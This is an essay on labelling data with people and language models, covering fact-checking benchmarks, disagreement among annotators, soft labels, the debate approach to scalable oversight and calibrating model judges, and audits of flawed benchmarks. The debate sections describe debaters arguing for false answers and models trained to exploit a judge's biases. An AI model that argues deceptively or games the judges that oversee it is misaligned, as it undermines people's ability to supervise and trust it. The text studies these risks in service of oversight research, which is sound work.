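Biographies are easy to check because most of the facts appear on a single page. Political claims are harder, but for these there is a comparison with professionals of the kind Marcus wanted. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 models could reproduce the verdicts of PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, on about 6,100 claims. PolitiFact uses six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", and the paper measured success with macro F1, an average over the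 six ratings on which 1 is perfect. Standard models scored between roughly 0.1 and 0.3 without outside sources. Models with built-in reasoning gained 0.06 on average, according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, and web search helped only moderately.

The best score rose to 0.90 when the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, but the models could often copy the answer, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict and the collection included the article about the claim under test. That is useful when a politician repeats an old claim, but the score is weak evidence of how well the models would judge new ones. The models date from early 2025 or before, and some of their errors were presumably between neighbouring ratings such as "True" and "Mostly True".

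The most demanding recent test uses claims from "deep research" reports, which are long scientific literature surveys written by AI agents. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found that SAFE was right on only 55.9% of these claims. It recognised 41% of the claims that the literature did support, because the evidence was usually spread over a whole paper and a search extract rarely contained it. Their checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads the full report for context, retrieves documents, asks follow-up questions about each one, and searches again if it still lacks enough evidence. It was right on 83.4% of the claims with the same underlying model as SAFE, GPT-4.1, and on 87.2% with GPT-5.

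Careful checking costs much more, though. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 costs $1.16 per claim, nearly 400 times what Gilardi and colleagues paid for a label. Checking related claims in groups of ten cuts this to $0.21, but accuracy falls to 76.3%.

Huang and colleagues also tested specialists who had each published a peer-reviewed paper in the area they were checking. The specialists correctly judged only 60.8% of the claims with known answers that the researchers had hidden among the rest. In the final test set, 120 of the 143 hidden claims were real sentences with an error inserted, so rejecting every hidden claim would have scored 84%. The specialists were evidently too willing to believe a plausible sentence. The 60.8% therefore measures how well they spotted planted errors, and their accuracy on an ordinary mix of claims could be quite different.

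The specialists did far better when they reviewed a model's verdict and reasons. In one round, the specialists working alone were right on 61% of the hidden claims and the model on 73%, but after the review the specialists were right on about 80%. When only one side had been right at first, the specialists usually ended with the correct answer, whether it was their own or the model's, but the review never helped when both had been wrong. After three rounds with successively stronger models, the specialists' accuracy reached 90.9%.

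Huang and colleagues also used the labels from this process to score the checkers. Two of the three models that the experts reviewed were versions of DeepFact-Eval, so its 83.4% may be somewhat too high, but that probably doesn't explain its lead of more than 27 points over SAFE. Automatic checking now comes close to careful people with internet access on simple facts with a clear source. For specialist claims, the best results so far come from an expert who reviews a good checker's work.

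### Where models still label badly

Models are known to be weaker in languages with little digital text and few labelled datasets. *On Limitations of LLM as Annotator for Low Resource Languages* (Jadhav, Shanbhag et al., 2024) compared general-purpose models with BERT models, a smaller and older type, that other researchers had trained on human-labelled Marathi text. GPT-4o, the best of the general-purpose models, scored 0.60 against BERT's 0.73 at sorting posts into four categories of hateful and ordinary speech, and 0.81 against 0.96 at sorting full news articles by subject. On sentiment it was slightly ahead, at 0.82 against 0.80. The BERT models had the advantage of being trained on how each dataset was labelled, and general-purpose models have improved a lot since 2024, so the gap is probably smaller now. But a team working in such a language can't assume that results from English will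 carry over, and it may have few human labels to test this with.

Models also struggle when researchers give a word a special meaning. In *Are Chatbots Reliable Text Annotators?* (Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues, 2025), three research assistants labelled tweets from US news organisations by whether they were political and whether they contained an "exemplar". In media research, an exemplar is a person whom a journalist mentions to illustrate a story, such as a passer-by giving an opinion. The assistants found the two tasks about equally easy, with agreement scores of 0.86 and 0.84.

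GPT-4 did well on political tweets, but with a generic prompt and no examples it found only about one in ten of the tweets that contained an exemplar. This is probably because everyone has some idea of what "political" means, while "exemplar" in ordinary English suggests a model of good behaviour. Prompts written for the task helped only a little. A small classifier trained on the assistants' labels was better than every language model at finding exemplars and matched GPT-4 on political tweets.

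These were older models too, and Gu and colleagues' experience with assassinations suggests that a full definition can help. In practice, though, high agreement among people did not help predict the failure. A team that had tested GPT-4 only on political tweets would have had good reason to trust it, and would then have missed most of the exemplars.

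## The case against a single correct label

The arguments for human labels and for model labels both rest on the assumption that each item has one correct label, which a good annotator will find. Researchers who call themselves perspectivists reject this assumption for many items. When two annotators give different labels, the cause may be the item rather than either annotator, and a dataset that keeps only the chosen label loses the record of their disagreement.

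### Disagreement as a signal

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, made the case from their work on medical texts. Workers read sentences with two marked terms and chose the relation each sentence expressed between them, such as "treats", "prevents" or "causes". Every worker chose "treats" for a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. Workers split between "treats" and "prevents" for a sentence reporting that during the Second World War, when antibiotics were in short supply, people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. A reader can infer that antibiotics probably treat typhus, since otherwise the shortage wouldn't matter, but the sentence doesn't state it.

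If all ten workers choose "treats" for one sentence, while six choose "treats" and four choose "prevents" for another, a majority vote labels both sentences "treats". A program learning from them would then give them equal weight. Aroyo and Welty, who hold that "disagreement is not noise but signal", instead give each sentence a clarity score. They divide the number of votes for the most popular relation by the square root of the sum of the squared vote counts. The first sentence scores 10 / √100, or 1, and the second scores 6 / √(36 + 16), or 0.83. Unclear sentences then count for less in training and testing. The method needs many workers, because the pattern of votes settled only at 15 to 20 workers per sentence.

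Aroyo and Welty also object to lengthening the codebook, the usual remedy for low agreement. Under one project's rules, annotators had to record Monica Lewinsky as located in Washington because a sentence said she had come somewhere else to escape the chaos in Washington. Such a rule raises agreement by making everyone give the same doubtful label.

Their boldest claim is that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" and closely tied to consensus. One of their own examples counts against it. A sentence mentioned the first doctor to identify the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease. Medical experts marked the relation as "causes" because they knew that haemophilia causes the disease, while crowd workers read the sentence more literally and marked no relation. The workers' label is better for a dataset about what sentences express, but the experts' label is better for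 a dataset about what causes joint disease, however many workers disagree.

### More annotators and more context

Such disagreement between annotators could come from careless work or from sentences taken out of context. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested both explanations on natural language inference, a task in which people assume that one sentence is true and judge whether a second one follows. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and had 50 Mechanical Turk workers rate each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After they removed unreliable workers and unusable ratings, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

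If the disagreement were only noise, the ratings for a pair should form one hump around the correct answer, wider for harder pairs. If people understand the pair in two different ways, the ratings should form two humps. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings per pair, fitted both shapes to the rest, and checked which one better predicted the ten. A two-humped curve can easily fit the ratings used to draw it, but it predicts other people's ratings better only if the split is real.

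About 20% of the pairs had a substantial second hump. In one such pair, people disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful. Most pairs had a single hump, so people usually agreed on one answer.

To test the effect of context, the researchers took sentences from Wikipedia and replaced one word in each with a related word. Raters compared the two words alone, the two sentences, or the new sentence with the whole original paragraph. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For example, raters who saw only the words "boating" and "picnicking" agreed that one might or might not involve the other. After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, a larger group thought the text ruled out picnicking and a smaller group thought it left the question open.

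Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call their comparison of context lengths exploratory because long paragraphs are also more tiring to read. Tiredness should scatter the ratings rather than split them into two groups, and paragraphs did no worse than sentences on their measure of such splits. Extra context therefore didn't remove the disagreement, but there is only weak evidence that it creates more. They kept the instructions light because they wanted to know how people ordinarily read. If a codebook had settled whether swatting is forceful, the labels would have shown how well people follow the codebook instead.

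Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term "human label variation" for legitimate differences like these, because "disagreement" suggests that someone is wrong. She is more cautious than Aroyo and Welty, and accepts a single correct label where people largely agree, as on the capital of Italy. This rule is convenient, but because it relies on agreement, it would give a single label to a mistake nearly everyone makes and no single label to a settled fact that many people get wrong. Her practical advice is easier to accept. She recommends that projects publish each annotator's labels as well as the combined one, so that later users can decide how to treat the differences.

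The case against a single correct label is strongest for preference labels, since two people can like different answers without either being mistaken. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that datasets should preserve such variation for its own sake. They cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were due purely to error.

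### Scoring a model against a soft label

Suppose ten annotators label the claim "The hotel is close to the station", and six mark it true and four false. The majority label is "true". The soft label is 0.60, the share who chose "true". One model gives "true" a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.60. Both models favour "true", so a count of correct answers can't separate them, but log loss can:

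loss = −[s × ln(p) + (1 − s) × ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the model's probability for "true", and s is the label's value, 1 for the majority label and 0.60 for the soft label. A lower loss is better.

| Model's probability for "true" | Loss against the majority label | Loss against the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The ranking reverses. Nearly all of the confident model's loss of 1.85 comes from the four annotators who chose the answer it had given a 1% chance. The other model's loss of 0.67 is the lowest possible for a 6–4 split. Subtracting that minimum leaves the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 1.18 for the confident model and 0 for the other. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) lists this divergence among the measures researchers use to test how well a model captures a range of human judgements.

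Models trained on majority labels don't automatically learn the range of human judgements. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested BERT, a leading language model in 2019, on pairs where its preferred answer matched the majority's. Its average loss against the human distribution was 0.37, compared with 0.03 expected from chance variation. BERT's confidence tended to vary by dataset rather than by individual pair. According to research reviewed in *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), more recent language models reproduce human disagreement only partly, and the results vary by model.

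A soft label from ten people is also a rough estimate. Ten annotators will split exactly 6–4 in favour of "true" about one time in five, whether the wider population is divided 50–50 or 70–30. The second model's perfect score may therefore be partly due to luck.

### When a model can estimate a group's opinion

Even when a label is supposed to record what a group thinks, asking members of the group isn't always the most accurate way to get it. Amin, Tian and colleagues show this in *From Fallback to Frontline* (ACL *Findings*, 2026). They asked people and models to estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find an online comment toxic. At least 50 members of each group had already rated the 120 comments, and their average rating served as the correct answer. Nobody making an estimate saw the ratings.

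Amin and colleagues divide the expected squared error of an average of k estimates into three parts:

error = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

μ is the bias, meaning how far the estimates are off on average. V is how much individual estimates vary around that average, and γ is the correlation between their errors. Collecting more estimates shrinks only the last part. People's estimates vary a lot and a model's vary little, so with few estimates a model can win even if it is somewhat biased.

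A group member who reports only her own opinion also gives a noisy estimate of the group's opinion. If 60% of women find a comment toxic, one woman's answer misses that figure by 40 percentage points if she says yes and by 60 if she says no. The expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. Averaging four women's answers reduces it to 0.06, which a model would match if its estimate were always off by about 24 points.

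In the experiment, one model estimate of women's judgements was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. That is useful to a project that can afford only three ratings per comment. But as the example shows, a model estimate can match that accuracy on a divisive comment and still be far from the group's true average.

The researchers expect models to do best when the group is broad or varied, when the budget allows only a few labels per item, or when the available annotators don't belong to the group. Women, for instance, made noticeably larger errors than men when estimating men's judgements.

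This advantage had limits. On a second dataset, about the safety of chatbot conversations, the model's errors grew as the groups became more specific, and generally as they became rarer. Human estimators were better than most models at predicting how men and non-binary people would differ over a particular comment. Switching on a model's reasoning mode sometimes made its estimates worse, apparently because the model began applying a definition of toxicity instead of estimating what people would say.

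The study covers only toxicity and chatbot safety, and Amin and colleagues warn against assuming the same result for political or cultural questions. They recommend regular checks by people, since a model that repeats the same biased estimate can look reliable. They also accept that some decisions should involve the people affected even if a model would be more accurate.

Piot and colleagues got a less favourable result on hate speech. None of their three models exceeded a kappa of 0.34 with the human majority, while individual annotators scored between 0.46 and 0.85 against the other annotators. A measure designed to allow for subjectivity did not close the gap. But the models were small and were asked for their own verdicts without a definition of hate speech, whereas Amin and colleagues asked for a prediction of other people's verdicts. The small models' labels still ranked hate speech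 detectors in roughly the same order as human labels did.

Amin and colleagues contrast their target with factual labels. A model's perfect estimate of how many people think the Eiffel Tower opened in 1887 would not help anyone find out when it opened.

### Which factual claims admit several answers

*Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) points out that most perspectivist research deals with clearly subjective tasks such as hate speech. But annotators also disagree on tasks that researchers regard as objective. In factual labelling, an annotator has to work out what a claim means before comparing it with the evidence, and careful people may interpret it differently. Once they settle on a precise meaning, there is usually only one correct answer, even if nobody can find it.

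The claim "Crime rose last year" doesn't specify a place or a measure. One annotator might check national police figures for all recorded crime, another a national survey of victims, and another the murder rate in her city. These figures can move in different directions, so the annotators may give different labels without anyone misreading a source. A soft label would record how many people happened to choose each measure, which is of little use to a fact-checker. It is better to write out each version of the claim and label it separately.

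Other claims need different treatment:

| Claim | Why annotators might disagree | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| "Crime rose last year" | The place and the measure are missing | A label for each complete version |
| "Joe caused his son's injury" | They accept the same events but differ on what counts as a cause | The share choosing each answer |
| "There are parallel universes" | Nobody knows | "Unknown" |
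| "She was born on 4 May 1961" | Someone made a mistake, or the sources conflict | The correct date, or "unverified" |

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) assembled a set of questions without a consensus. In one, Joe stops to help an injured person and is late collecting his son from school. A neighbour drives the boy home, and a drunk driver hits their car. People can agree about everything that happened and still disagree about whether Joe caused the resulting injury.

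Radharapu and colleagues describe all their questions as having more than one valid answer. That suits Joe's case, but their questions also include "Are there parallel universes?" and "Were Adam and Eve real historical figures?". People disagree about these because the evidence is missing or because their beliefs differ, which doesn't make both answers true. The five models in the study, including GPT-4o, were fairly neutral when they answered such questions directly, but much more likely to take a side when they judged other answers or took part in a debate. A dataset that used those verdicts as labels would contain confident answers to unsolved questions.

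A date of birth has one correct answer, however annotators vote. George Washington's two published dates of birth, 11 February 1731 and 22 February 1732, are the same day in two calendars. Votes can be evidence about a date, but the share of votes for a date is not the probability that it is right. Suppose ten annotators are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, and that true and false claims are equally common. If six mark a date correct and four mark it wrong, the odds that it is correct are 0.8⁶ × 0.2⁴ to 0.2⁶ × 0.8⁴, or 16 to 1. That is a probability of 94%, while the soft label, which is the share of annotators who marked the date correct, is 0.60.

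### Popular errors are still errors

Many people wrongly believe that humans use only 10% of their brains. If seven out of ten annotators mark this claim true, the majority label is wrong and the soft label is 0.70. A model that gives the claim a 70% chance of being true has a loss of 0.61 against the soft label, while a better-informed model that gives it 1% has a loss of 3.23. The soft label penalised unjustified confidence in the hotel example, but here it penalises a correct judgement.

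Careful perspectivists accept this objection. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) notes that disagreement on factual matters can come from annotators' errors, including those caused by misinformation. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, say that annotators might reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". They also consider it unreasonable to give medical labelling to people without medical training, and they warn that a system tailored to each user could reinforce misinformation the user already believes.

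Separating errors from legitimate variation is difficult in practice, and both Plank and Xu et al. treat the problem as unsolved. Aroyo and Welty's method removes workers who regularly disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with any other worker. They report that their measures are more than 90% effective at identifying low-quality workers. But as with the Dawid-Skene model, when most workers share a misconception, the method can penalize the one worker who is right.

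Asking annotators for their reasons should help. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) describes datasets in which people gave both a label and an explanation. Someone who says that crime rose can name the figures she used, but someone who says that we use 10% of our brains is unlikely to have good evidence. The factual label for the brain claim should be "false". The dataset can still keep the seven votes, which would be useful to anyone studying misconceptions, as long as it stores them separately from that label.

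## The case for calibrating model debates against humans before scaling them

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge reads the exchange and decides which label to assign. The evidence presented may correct a judge's mistaken belief, such as the belief that humans use only 10% of their brains. If the judge is also a model, debates can produce labels in very large numbers. Before using debates at that scale, researchers should calibrate the judge by comparing its verdicts with people's on a sample.

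### How debate and consultancy work

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method for training models on questions that are too hard for people to judge unaided. Two copies of a model play a game:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information.
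5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so training pushes both towards whatever wins.

In the original game, both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. Experiments usually assign one debater the wrong answer so that researchers can see whether the honest side wins.

Suppose two debaters are advising a judge on where to go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can follow this exchange even if she knew neither fact beforehand. It leaves out beaches, prices and many other considerations, but Irving and colleagues argue that strong debaters will go straight to the points that decide the question, so a single debate is evidence of how other debates on the same question would have gone.

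All of this depends on their claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend a whole story against an opponent who needs to find only one flaw. Say Alice gives a false figure for the number of primes up to a million. She must also give a figure for each half of the range, and if the two add up to her total, at least one is false. Bob, her opponent, points to that half, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can check. Bob has to count the primes to do this, but the judge only has to add pairs of figures and check one number.

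Few real disputes can be divided this neatly. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses "obfuscated arguments", in which the honest debater can only guess where the flaw lies. Irving and colleagues themselves treat the claim as one to test for each kind of question.

Researchers need a baseline to find out whether debate helps. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced one called consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it, but no opponent argues back. The researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it will be right 50% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares consultancy to ordinary chatbot use, where one person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

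But most chatbots are right more than half the time on ordinary questions, so consultancy is probably a weak baseline, as *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) says. The paper also tests "open consultancy", in which the consultant chooses its own answer, and finds that the judge is equally convinced whether the choice is right or wrong. In another variant, double consultancy, the judge reads a case for each answer, but neither side can reply to the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) uses this variant to isolate the effect of refutation. Researchers also ask the judge the question without any arguments, in case it can already answer correctly.

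### From expensive labels to a human check

The argument for calibration starts with the cost of human judgement. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) give the example of a model that drafts legal contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so someone has to check every passage, but paying experts to read a whole contract for one training label is too expensive. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a debate can reduce the human work to a small, fixed number of judgements, however long the contract is.

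Even a few human judgements per debate add up over a million debates. Irving and colleagues therefore suggested training a model to predict the human verdict and letting it judge most debates. They expected this to work because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one, so the judge could be weaker than the debaters and learn from less data.

But a model judge may be swayed by different things than a person. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) lists known biases of model judges that also matter when they read debates. Model judges can favour an answer because of where it appears, because it is longer, or because they wrote it. The newest evidence of a difference is the main result of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), as stated in its title.

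A second model is a poor check on the first. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) analyzed debates in which the models could retrieve evidence and found that leading model judges often agreed strongly, partly because they came from the same family. Accuracy estimates based on their consensus did not reliably match the official scores.

People should judge a sample of the debates before the method is scaled up. Irving and colleagues proposed showing the same debate to the model and to a human to measure how closely their judgments match. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) proposed starting even earlier, with human debaters as well as human judges, because nobody knew whether people were good enough at judging debates for the method to work. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) reported that the team was training model judges to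 be better proxies for human ones. The team used model judges mainly to speed up its research, and would have wanted much more validation before relying on them to align a real system.

This conclusion is modest because a few hundred human verdicts cost much less than a large dataset of bad labels. It is less obvious what those verdicts should measure.

### Preferred, believed or true

Suppose two models debate whether the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. Blue argues vividly and confidently that it is. Red argues clumsily that it isn't, based on the wall's width. One reader might prefer Blue's performance but believe Red because the arithmetic is convincing, while another might believe Blue. The verified answer is that the wall is not visible, and it doesn't depend on what either reader thinks.

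A judge can be calibrated against the debater people prefer, the answer they believe after the debate, or the answer that outside evidence establishes. Only the last is a factual label. Irving and colleagues' sample instruction, to reward "the most useful true thing", mixes usefulness with truth. In an informal trial, Irving and Askell used a clearer form, on which judges reported who they thought was telling the truth and how confident they had been before and after reading. Comparing the two confidence levels shows whether the debate changed anyone's mind.

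UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, separates two sources of error in its outline of a safety argument based on debate. People may be systematically wrong about reality, and a simulated judge may systematically mispredict what people would decide. Suppose that people pick the true answer in 90% of two-sided debates, and that a model matches their verdict in 90%. The model could be right in 80% to 100% of the debates, depending on whether it disagrees with people when they are right or when they are wrong. A team that wants factual labels therefore has to measure both errors.

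### A calibration, step by step

A team that wants to label 50,000 claims by debate could combine these researchers' suggestions as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of several hundred debates from the ones it wants to label, and set some aside for a final test.
2. Show each finished transcript to several people, who work separately. A live debate can give the liar away through hesitation, which a model judge would never see.
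3. Measure how far the people agree before they discuss anything. If they split evenly, they haven't given the model a verdict to match, so an expert should settle the case or the team should record the split.
4. Run the model judge on the same transcripts, and again with the debaters in the opposite order. Record each verdict and the model's confidence in it.
5. Correct the model's confidence.
6. Test the correction on the debates set aside in step 1.
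7. Let the model label the cases in which its corrected confidence is high enough, and send the rest to people.

The human judges' comments are worth reading too. In one of Irving and Askell's informal trials, on theoretical computer science, a layperson who watched the debate live sided with the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question, which the honest debater never noticed. In the next debate, Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout.

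For step 5, suppose the team compares the model with its reference verdicts on 400 debates and groups them by the model's confidence:

| Confidence the model reports | Debates | Verdicts that are right | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100 | 58 | 0.58 |
| 0.75 | 100 | 65 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 72 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 95 | 0.95 |

The model is right on 72 of the 100 debates in which it reports 90% confidence, so the team reads its 0.90 as 0.72. An answer counts as right if it matches the reference the team chose. If that reference was the human majority, 0.72 is the chance that the model's answer matches the majority's, which may differ from the chance that the answer is true. With only 100 debates, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 80%, which is one reason for the test in step 6.

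Temperature scaling needs less data because it fits one number to the whole sample. It divides the model's raw scores for the two answers by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a baseline. If the best-fitting T is 2.33, a confidence of 0.60 becomes 0.54, 0.90 becomes 0.72 and 0.99 becomes 0.88. This correction doesn't fit the table's top group, where the model was right 95% of the time, so a team with enough data may prefer to correct each group separately. Temperature scaling also never changes which answer the model favours.

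Judges that give scores may need a different correction. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compared human and model ratings of debate speeches. Some models agreed with people as closely as people agreed with one another, but strong models tended to give lower scores than the human annotators.

### Selective evaluation

Step 7 requires a cut-off. *Trust or Escalate* (2025) shows how to choose one that guarantees a given level of agreement with people. The model labels a case only if its confidence is at least λ, and otherwise abstains. The user picks a tolerated rate of disagreement, α, and a tolerated chance, δ, that the guarantee fails. The method then looks for the lowest λ that satisfies

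P(model agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

with probability at least 1 − δ. It starts from the highest confidence and works down, stopping when the data no longer support the guarantee.

Suppose α and δ are both 10%, and human majorities are the reference in the table. At a confidence of 0.99, the model disagrees with people on 5 of 100 debates. If its true rate of disagreement were 10%, it would do this well only about 6% of the time, which is below δ, so the cut-off passes. With 7 disagreements it would have failed, even though 93% agreement is above the required 90%, because a model with a true disagreement rate of 10% would do at least that well about one time in five. Lowering the cut-off to 0.90 adds 100 debates and 28 disagreements, so that cut-off clearly fails. The model may therefore label only the top group, a quarter of the debates, and people have to judge the rest.

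*Trust or Escalate* tested the method on pairs of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement with people. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the method met the target 90.8% of the time and labelled 55.7% of the cases on average. Accepting every GPT-4 verdict never met the target, and a heuristic cut-off met it only 42% of the time. Raising the target to 95% reduced the share of cases labelled to 28.9%.

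The method saves money by trying a cheap model first and using a stronger one only if the cheap one isn't confident enough. With a target of 80% on a set of chatbot conversations, it labelled 79.1% of the cases, and models cheaper than GPT-4 judged most of these.

Its confidence figure comes from "simulated annotators". The researchers show the model a few examples labelled by one person and ask for a verdict, then repeat this with other people's examples and average the results. Confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree. For GPT-4 on one dataset, this method cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual agreement from 0.217 to 0.095.

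The guarantee applies to the accepted cases as a group, not to any particular label. It also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration sample, which may stop being true. The experiments measured agreement with majority human preferences. The same statistics would work with verified answers instead, but the team would have to collect them.

### Fitting a judge to the range of verdicts

Li and colleagues train judges to predict soft labels, in this case the share of people who would prefer each answer. If several people have labelled each item, the judge can learn directly from the share. If each item has only one label, they use reinforcement learning with a Brier reward:

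reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Here p is the judge's probability that people prefer answer B, and y is 1 if the annotator chose B and 0 if not. Suppose 60% of people prefer B. A judge that always reports 1 receives an average reward of 0.60, and one that always reports 0.50 receives 0.75. Reporting 0.60 gives 0.76, the highest possible average. The reward therefore favours an accurate estimate of the split, even though the judge never sees more than one vote per item.

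In their experiments, 50,000 items with one label each trained better judges than 5,000 items with ten. The method raised the agreement of Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, with the majority from 81% to 87%, and reduced its squared error in predicting the split from 0.116 to 0.076. Temperature scaling alone, which takes much less compute, achieved most of that improvement, reducing the error to 0.084. Training had a larger advantage over temperature scaling on a second model.

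Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing randomly chosen personas, cast the votes used in training and in the main test. The results therefore show that a judge can learn a distribution of votes, but they are weaker evidence that it can learn the distribution of human votes. On a separate dataset with human labels, the trained Gemma model agreed with people 73% of the time.

### Does calibration copy human bias?

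People tend to accept an argument more readily when they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. A judge model trained on people's verdicts can learn this bias, and debaters trained to win will then exploit it. Irving and Askell expect debate to amplify the judge's existing strengths or biases, so it would improve a good judge but could lead a biased one to reward convincing, wrong arguments.

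*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gives a possible example from ordinary model judging. In one family of models trained as judges, a larger version improved but a smaller one got worse. The researchers attribute the decline to biases in the training data, which they think the model learned and amplified.

Correcting a judge's confidence is less risky in this respect than retraining it, because the verdicts stay the same. But if, for example, the judge shares a common misconception about the Great Wall, it will agree with most people, and the correction will leave it confident in a wrong answer. Selective evaluation would then accept the label without sending it to a person.

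A team should calibrate against verified answers wherever it has them. Irving and colleagues did this in a small experiment where two programs debated the identity of a handwritten digit by revealing a few pixels at a time. The judge was trained on correctly labelled images, so its training did not depend on anyone's opinion of the debate. A team can also use verified answers to find out which people judge well, then give their verdicts more weight on other questions.

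Irving and Askell point out, though, that if developers had correct answers to every question, they could train on them directly and wouldn't need debate. UK AISI adds that people's accuracy in a field like mathematics may not carry over to fields where nobody can verify the answer. In those fields, researchers can only check whether verdicts look reasonable and test for biases they already know about.

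The reply still holds for factual labels, because many claims are expensive but possible to verify. A team that can't afford to verify 50,000 claims may be able to verify 400 from the same pool, and should calibrate the judge against those instead of against a vote. For questions that people judge badly and nobody can verify, Irving and Askell recommend giving up and preventing the system from pretending to answer, which in a dataset means leaving the label blank.

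## Does disagreement show error or ambiguity?

When a judge and the reference label differ on an item, the team calibrating the judge has to know why before it corrects either one. Sometimes an annotator has made a mistake, as Ben did when he skimmed the passage about the Eiffel Tower. Sometimes the rule is unclear. "The Eiffel Tower opened in March 1889" is true if "opened" means the inauguration, but false if it means the first day of public admission, in May. Sometimes the item supports more than one answer under any reasonable rule. If a columnist calls a minister's speech "brave" and nothing else in the text shows whether she is being sarcastic, careful readers can disagree about whether she is praising him.

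Ten annotators might split 6–4 because some made a mistake, because the codebook is unclear, or because the item is ambiguous, so the votes alone don't show the cause. If someone made a mistake, checking the evidence exposes it, and that person will often concede. If the codebook is unclear, annotators who relabel the items separately under a clearer one should agree more. If they still disagree after both steps and can each defend their answer, the item probably has no single correct label, or nobody knows it yet. Annotators can also report the cause themselves. Imamovic and colleagues gave their students an "ambiguous" label for sentences that fitted more than one category, and a separate "uncertain" label.

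### What audits of expert answers found

FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. According to a May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch thought most of the flags were correct, but planned a thorough human review before releasing new scores. The corrected set came out on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which implies an original set of 350. The changelog doesn't separate wrong answers from badly worded questions.

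For coding benchmarks, the ground truth is usually a set of tests that a program has to pass. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real software projects, and three engineers independently reviewed each task before the benchmark's release in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they raised. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

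In 49 of these tasks, the tests required details that the task description didn't mention. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the instructions. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features, such as fixes for three bugs when the description covered one. The reference solutions may all have worked, but it was a mistake to treat each one as the only correct answer.

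OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports the results. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher who read their summaries judged 200 tasks to be broken. Five engineers per task also reviewed the same 286 and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

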